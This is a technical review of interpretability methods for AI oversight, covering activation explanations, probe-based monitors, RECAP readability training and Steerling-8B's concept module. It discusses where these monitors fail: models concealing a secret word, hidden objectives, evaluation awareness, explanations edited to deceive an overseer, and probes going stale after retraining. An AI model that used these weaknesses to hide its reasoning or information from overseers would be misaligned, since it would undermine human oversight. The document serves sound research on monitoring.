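In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to rebuild the activation from the last 12 tokens of the source text, without an explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, within the range of Anthropic's finished systems. Those tokens identify the activation fairly well, but they contain no information about how the model interpreted them.

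The objection also applies to evaluation awareness. The experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 showed that something in its activations changes with how much a situation resembles a test. *Identify Without Explaining* points out that this could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts or of benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. All three would respond the same way to steering and to more realistic prompts.

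Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that some of the wording in their explanations relates to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the explanation mentioned the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activation. In about half the attempts, the model used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme instead.

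In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model in the same way as before, which made it more likely to give an odd number. Unlike "mouse", "penalty" was not itself the new answer. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

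*Identify Without Explaining* accepts that these edits reached states that influence the output, but argues that the evidence came from the steering, not the reconstruction score. It suggests using the same procedure routinely. An auditor would edit a claim about what an activation does, rebuild the activation from the original and edited versions, and steer the model with the difference. If the edit barely changed the reconstruction, the claim would stay marked as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor could check whether the model's behaviour changed as the claim predicted. This is easy for the planned rhyme, but for a hidden objective it may be unclear what behaviour to expect.

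### Telling a true account from a false one

Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a monitor choose between competing accounts. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote a short true account and then changed one or two claims to make false versions. Monitors ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Denamganaï measured their gain over the score they would get with evidence from the wrong conversation, on a scale where 0 percent means the evidence did not help and 100 percent means a perfect ranking.

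With Qwen, monitors gained 58 to 74 percent when identifying which conversation an account described. When the task was to tell the true account from close rivals, a language model reading the explanation gained only 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same monitor gained 92 to 100 percent when it could read the conversation itself, so for an overseer who has the conversation, the explanation is a very poor substitute.

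The explanations would be more valuable if they revealed something the conversation does not. Denamganaï looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which required running the model again without the hint. A linear probe trained for this one question could detect this from the activation in both models. But the explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little of the information.

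### Better explanations and too much training

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written and the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

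This is a better argument for the method than a high FVE, but a stronger overseer might not need the explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen on the same questions when it read only the text. The explanations would matter more if the inspected model were more capable than its overseer, but these experiments did not test that case.

Bazzani and Mossing also trained their verbalizer to read activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of activations at earlier positions. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge model also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. These changes improved results on most of their evaluations. The final stage substantially raised the accuracy of checkable claims, but it also made the verbalizer less sensitive to concepts that the researchers injected into the activations.

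The reward for factual claims can be used only briefly, because when Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. The judge also neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, because it cannot check them. The method therefore makes explanations more accurate about the text, which the overseer can usually read, but does not directly train the verbalizer to be accurate about the model.

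Longer training on the reconstruction objective could also make the explanations worse. Scores on every evaluation improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem and less informative about when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced these facts with others that help more with reconstruction but less with auditing. For most of training, the verbalizer still got better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. A developer who stopped training at the best FVE could therefore get a worse tool for some audits.

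Neither longer training nor the new recipe made the explanations much more useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe found such information in two other models, so at least in those models the explanations left out information that the activations contained.

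Explaining the activation at every token also becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because the verbalizer in Anthropic's system writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations and explaining the average. This made it easier to detect that Qwen was inventing a result, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to detect, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

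Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

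## Keeping chosen content readable instead of everything

Sparse codes and written explanations describe a model without changing it, so a fact that training has left hard to read stays hard to read. Developers could instead train the model to keep certain facts readable. In the ten-coin example, keeping the answer and one fact for the overseer took 2 bits, while exact reconstruction took 10, so preserving a short list of facts should be a much smaller burden than preserving everything. Experiments on language models have measured this burden for a few hundred facts about the text and for more than 33,000 named concepts.

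### Why a model should not learn to match its own reconstruction

One way to make activations easier to explain is to pull each one towards the version a reader can rebuild. Dingeto tried this on small language models trained on the template stories used to study private codes. At every strength tested, the models predicted text as well as before, but probes could no longer recover details such as the place or which object a character was carrying.

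This happens because training can lower the reconstruction loss by removing whatever the reader misses. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, h = (a, b), each with variance 1, and the reader recovers only a. It rebuilds ĥ = (a, 0), and the average squared error is

E‖h − ĥ‖² = E[b²] = 1.

If the model is frozen, the error can fall only if the reader learns to recover b. If the model's weights can change too, training can remove b from the activation, which makes the reconstruction perfect because there is less to reconstruct. The language-modelling loss doesn't prevent this if later layers don't need b. In Dingeto's models, both the old probes and newly fitted ones failed, so the details had not just moved to a different direction. Reconstructing a photograph avoids this problem because the encoder cannot change the photograph.

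Old probes failed for a different reason. Their accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the details were still present. Multiplying the new activations by a suitable matrix and adding an offset restored the probes' accuracy. Fitting this correction required about 7,000 pairs of activations but no labels. Anyone monitoring a model with probes therefore has to recalibrate them after further training.

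### Training with outside targets

Dingeto's own method, introduced earlier, is RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It trains a model jointly with linear predictors, or heads, which take one hidden layer as input and predict targets that the model cannot alter. The total loss includes the heads' loss, multiplied by a weight w.

On the template stories, fresh probes read the designated details perfectly in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Natural language autoencoders trained on these models produced text that gave the designated details correctly almost every time, without the private codes that had appeared before.

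Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a public language model with 160 million parameters, on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The heads read the sixth layer and predicted which words from a list of common content words had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which of them, if any, was eight tokens back. These answers come from the text, so nobody had to label anything.

The table shows how well fresh probes distinguish passages that contain a word from those that don't. The AUC is the same score as the AUROC, but on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing scores 0.5.

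| Designated words | Head weight w | Increase in loss (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64, unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64, balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512, balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

Balancing gives extra weight to the passages that contain a word. Without it, training with 512 words failed even though the heads reached a low loss. If a word appears in 1 percent of passages, a head that always predicts "absent" is right 99 percent of the time. The heads learned this shortcut, and fresh probes could read nothing new.

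### Why 512 words cost more than 64

An increase of 0.010 nats in loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 1 percent. With 64 balanced words, the 95 percent interval for the change in loss across three training runs was −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so Dingeto detected no increase, but a small one is possible. With 512 words, the probability fell by 13 to 18 percent, a substantial drop similar in size to the damage from running several larger models on activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders.

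The jump resembles a layer running out of capacity, but the number of bits is probably not the limit. Recording whether a passage contains a word that appears in 1 percent of passages takes 0.08 bits, so 512 such words need at most about 41 bits, and the layer has 768 numbers to store them in. Linear heads require more space, because each word needs a direction that a weighted sum can pick out. Giving 512 words separate directions would use two thirds of the 768 dimensions. The model's other computations would have to fit into the remaining third or overlap with the words.

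The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because the heads also had ten times as much weight in the 512-word runs as in the balanced 64-word runs. At the higher weight, using 64 unbalanced words raised the loss by 0.064 nats, so the weight may account for part of the jump. Single runs are also noisy. In a series with 64 unbalanced words, the loss rose by 0.052 nats at w = 0.1 but only 0.027 at w = 0.3.

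The design of the heads also matters. Moving linear heads to the ninth layer again raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, while nonlinear heads at the sixth layer raised it by 0.09 nats and made the words no easier to read.

### What a monitor gains

To test whether readable facts help an overseer, Dingeto built a monitor that checks written explanations against probes. On the template stories, it flagged a statement if a probe was more than 90 percent confident of a different value. If the probe was less confident than that, the monitor gave no verdict.

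With the ordinary model, the monitor could judge only 37 percent of 1,200 statements about details the model had already read. Of the 1,200 statements, 733 were false, and the monitor caught 27 of those with no false alarms. With the RECAP model, the monitor could judge all 1,200 statements, but none of them was false. The test therefore shows that the monitor could confirm true statements, but not that it caught more false ones. The explanations also included 800 statements about parts of the story the model had not yet read. The monitor could not judge any of these, and 706 were false. These results come from one scenario and one training run.

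The test of the Pythia-160M monitor did include false statements about designated words. The monitor's probe ranked a true statement above a false one 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for the control. It caught 93 percent of the false statements, and 87 percent of the statements it flagged were false. It also remained accurate in tests where someone edited the explanations to deceive the overseer.

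The explanations improved less than the probes. When an explanation of the RECAP model named a word, the word had appeared in the passage 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the control. A probe tuned to find the same share of the words was right about 80 percent of the time. Using a larger reader or rewarding it directly for true statements did not close the gap. An overseer who has a probe for a fact should therefore use it, and the explanation adds little about that fact.

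These gains appeared only for the designated words. For the next 64 words by frequency, the monitor's AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it, a difference within the noise. In the template stories, designating some details made the others harder to read, but this did not happen in Pythia.

An overseer who had the passage could also have checked for these words by reading it. The experiment therefore shows that training can keep chosen facts readable, but not that an overseer learned anything new about the model from them.

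### Facts the model keeps but hardly uses

The readable form disappeared quickly once the heads were removed. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without them, the AUC for the designated words fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85. After 2,000 steps it was 0.79–0.81, barely above the control. The decline was the same when Dingeto fine-tuned on new text of the same kind as before, so a change of subject did not cause it.

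Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90, but Dingeto did not measure how this affected language modelling. Developers usually fine-tune a model after its initial training, so they would have to keep the heads during fine-tuning too. Restoring the readable form later would take a lot of training, because the heads learned slowly at the low weight. After 400 steps, those predicting the word eight tokens back were still near chance.

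The decline suggests that keeping the words in this form helped little with the language-modelling task. In a more direct test, Dingeto replaced the activations that held the designated content, and the model's behaviour barely changed. RECAP can therefore show an overseer what information a model holds without showing whether the model uses it. The model could base a decision on information stored elsewhere, in a form that no head covers. These results come from a single small language model, and a larger one might behave differently.

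### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, builds a much longer list of concepts into its computation. Guide Labs sells this approach and serves the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that readability barely reduces capability.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how a concept module splits the model's final activation h into three parts:

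h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, û is a weighted sum of 101,196 directions that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score ℓ_y of each possible token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for y. An overseer can calculate exactly how much each named concept raised or lowered the score. This is evidence of what the model uses, which RECAP's probes don't provide. It covers only the last step, however, and doesn't explain how the model arrived at the concepts.

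An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. Each label states that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore combines the model's probabilities for the individual tokens, kₜ, into the probability that the concept occurs at least once,

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ),

and compares the result with the label.

Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original activation when the model runs. The output layer receives everything it would have received without the module, so the module is not a strict bottleneck. Training encourages the model to rely on the concepts rather than ε, for example by randomly dropping ε. Before instruction tuning, named and unnamed concepts together supplied 87.6 percent of the total size of the three contributions to the output scores. This figure doesn't isolate the share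 from the named concepts, which are the only ones an overseer could have chosen in advance.

Models perform worse without ε, the channel for leftover information. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prediction loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. The model still had its unnamed concepts, and removing those too would probably have reduced performance further.

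An earlier report from the same company is hard to reconcile with this result. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a module without the leftover channel. They trained models of three sizes with and without the module and reported almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. The later test is better evidence about the channel because it changed only the channel.

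### The cost at equal compute

The best evidence on the module's overall cost comes from controlled comparisons. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, each with and without the module. Autoregressive models predict the next token, while diffusion models, including Steerling-8B, fill in masked ones. All used the same data and optimiser settings. The researchers trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets, counting the module's own operations, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They then fitted a power law,

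lowest loss = constant × C^α,

where C is the training compute. The last column gives the reduction in loss that each exponent implies.

| Model | Exponent α | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

Models with the module therefore improved slightly faster as compute grew. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed length of the concept list, which makes the module take up a larger share of a small model's parameters, from about 89 percent in the smallest model to 4 percent in Steerling-8B. They expect the faster improvement to level off at larger scales.

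Guide Labs describes the drop in performance as a small, fixed offset. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of the technical report, goes further and says that models with and without the module have the same slope and a constant gap. The fitted slopes differ, so the gap cannot be exactly constant. Madsen and colleagues also express the offset as a change in exponents, not in nats, so it is hard to compare with RECAP's drop in performance.

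A formula fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats is the formula's prediction error, not the increase in loss caused by the concept module. Measuring that increase at this size would require an 8B model trained in the same way without the module, which the comparison did not include.

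Madsen and colleagues describe the sweeps as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Within the tested range, there is no sign of a penalty that grows with scale, but applying this result to much larger models is an extrapolation.

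Madsen and colleagues measured how one further readability requirement affects performance. They trained the model to express a concept whenever someone adds that concept's direction to its activations. In otherwise matching runs of 10 billion tokens, adding this training changed scores on five benchmarks by −1.6 to +1.4 percentage points, with no clear overall loss.

### Comparison with other companies' models

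Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used more compute. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, before instruction tuning.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
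| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8 percent, about 6 points above Steerling-8B. The company presents this as competitive given the difference in compute. But the models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the module.

Training data clearly affected Steerling-8B's scores. A final stage of training with more mathematics and code raised its score on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic problems, from 14.0 to 44.4 percent. LLaMA2 scored 13.1 percent and DeepSeek 17.4. Without GSM8K, both of those models have a higher average than Steerling-8B. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, while five other models scored between 27.9 and 55.4. The comparison with other models shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but the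 controlled sweeps are much better evidence of how much the module reduces capability.

### Whether the concepts become easier to read

Guide Labs argues that larger models are also easier to understand. Its paper *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models detected the named concepts more accurately and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct. More data mainly improved the match between a concept's name and the words its direction promotes.

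These measures mostly test whether the module works as its designers intended, not whether an overseer finds more problems. As with RECAP's unbalanced heads, a low average detection error is also weak evidence that the model can tell when a rare concept is present. The error is averaged over all 33,732 named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage contained ten of them, a model that gave every concept the same low probability would have an error of about 0.003 nats, compared with Steerling-8B's 0.002.

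Steering gives better evidence that the names mean something. Madsen and colleagues added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the pretrained model's activations and had another language model rate how strongly the resulting text expressed each concept, from 0 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.03 to 1.07, although the text became somewhat less fluent. About a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, never became active in the module at any steering strength. This is a serious gap because an overseer may care most about rare concepts. Later training did raise the average rating to 1.25.

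### Choosing what to keep

Both methods require someone to decide before or during training which facts an overseer will need. The list doesn't have to include every fact, because an overseer can work some out from others. For example, if two coin flips are readable, the overseer can tell whether they match. But RECAP did not protect words outside its list. Steerling-8B's named concepts mostly describe the subject matter of the training text, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, which an overseer could usually find by reading the text. Its unnamed concepts may include more revealing ones, but someone has to interpret them after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

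The facts that matter most for oversight are often the hardest to turn into training targets. In the earlier example of a model that approves a loan despite a forged payslip, developers could collect payslips that auditors have marked as genuine or forged and train a head to predict the mark. This would reward the model for detecting forgeries, which may be useful in itself. But a probe could then read "forged" from an activation even if the decision to approve the loan didn't depend on it. Developers can also label which prompts are safety tests, but those labels don't show whether the model suspects it is being tested.

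Experiments on the model itself could supply suitable labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict whether and how another model's answer would change if part of its prompt were removed or one of its activations replaced. The training labels came from making these changes and recording the results, so they reflect what the model under study used. That model stayed fixed, so the training neither reduced its capability nor made its activations more readable. Developers could in principle use such results as targets for RECAP, but neither paper tests this, and the labels would become outdated as training changed the model.

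If an incident reveals that the list omitted an important fact, developers can add a head for it and retrain the model. Retraining would help with future decisions, but stored activations from the incident would still hold the fact only in whatever form the old model left it.
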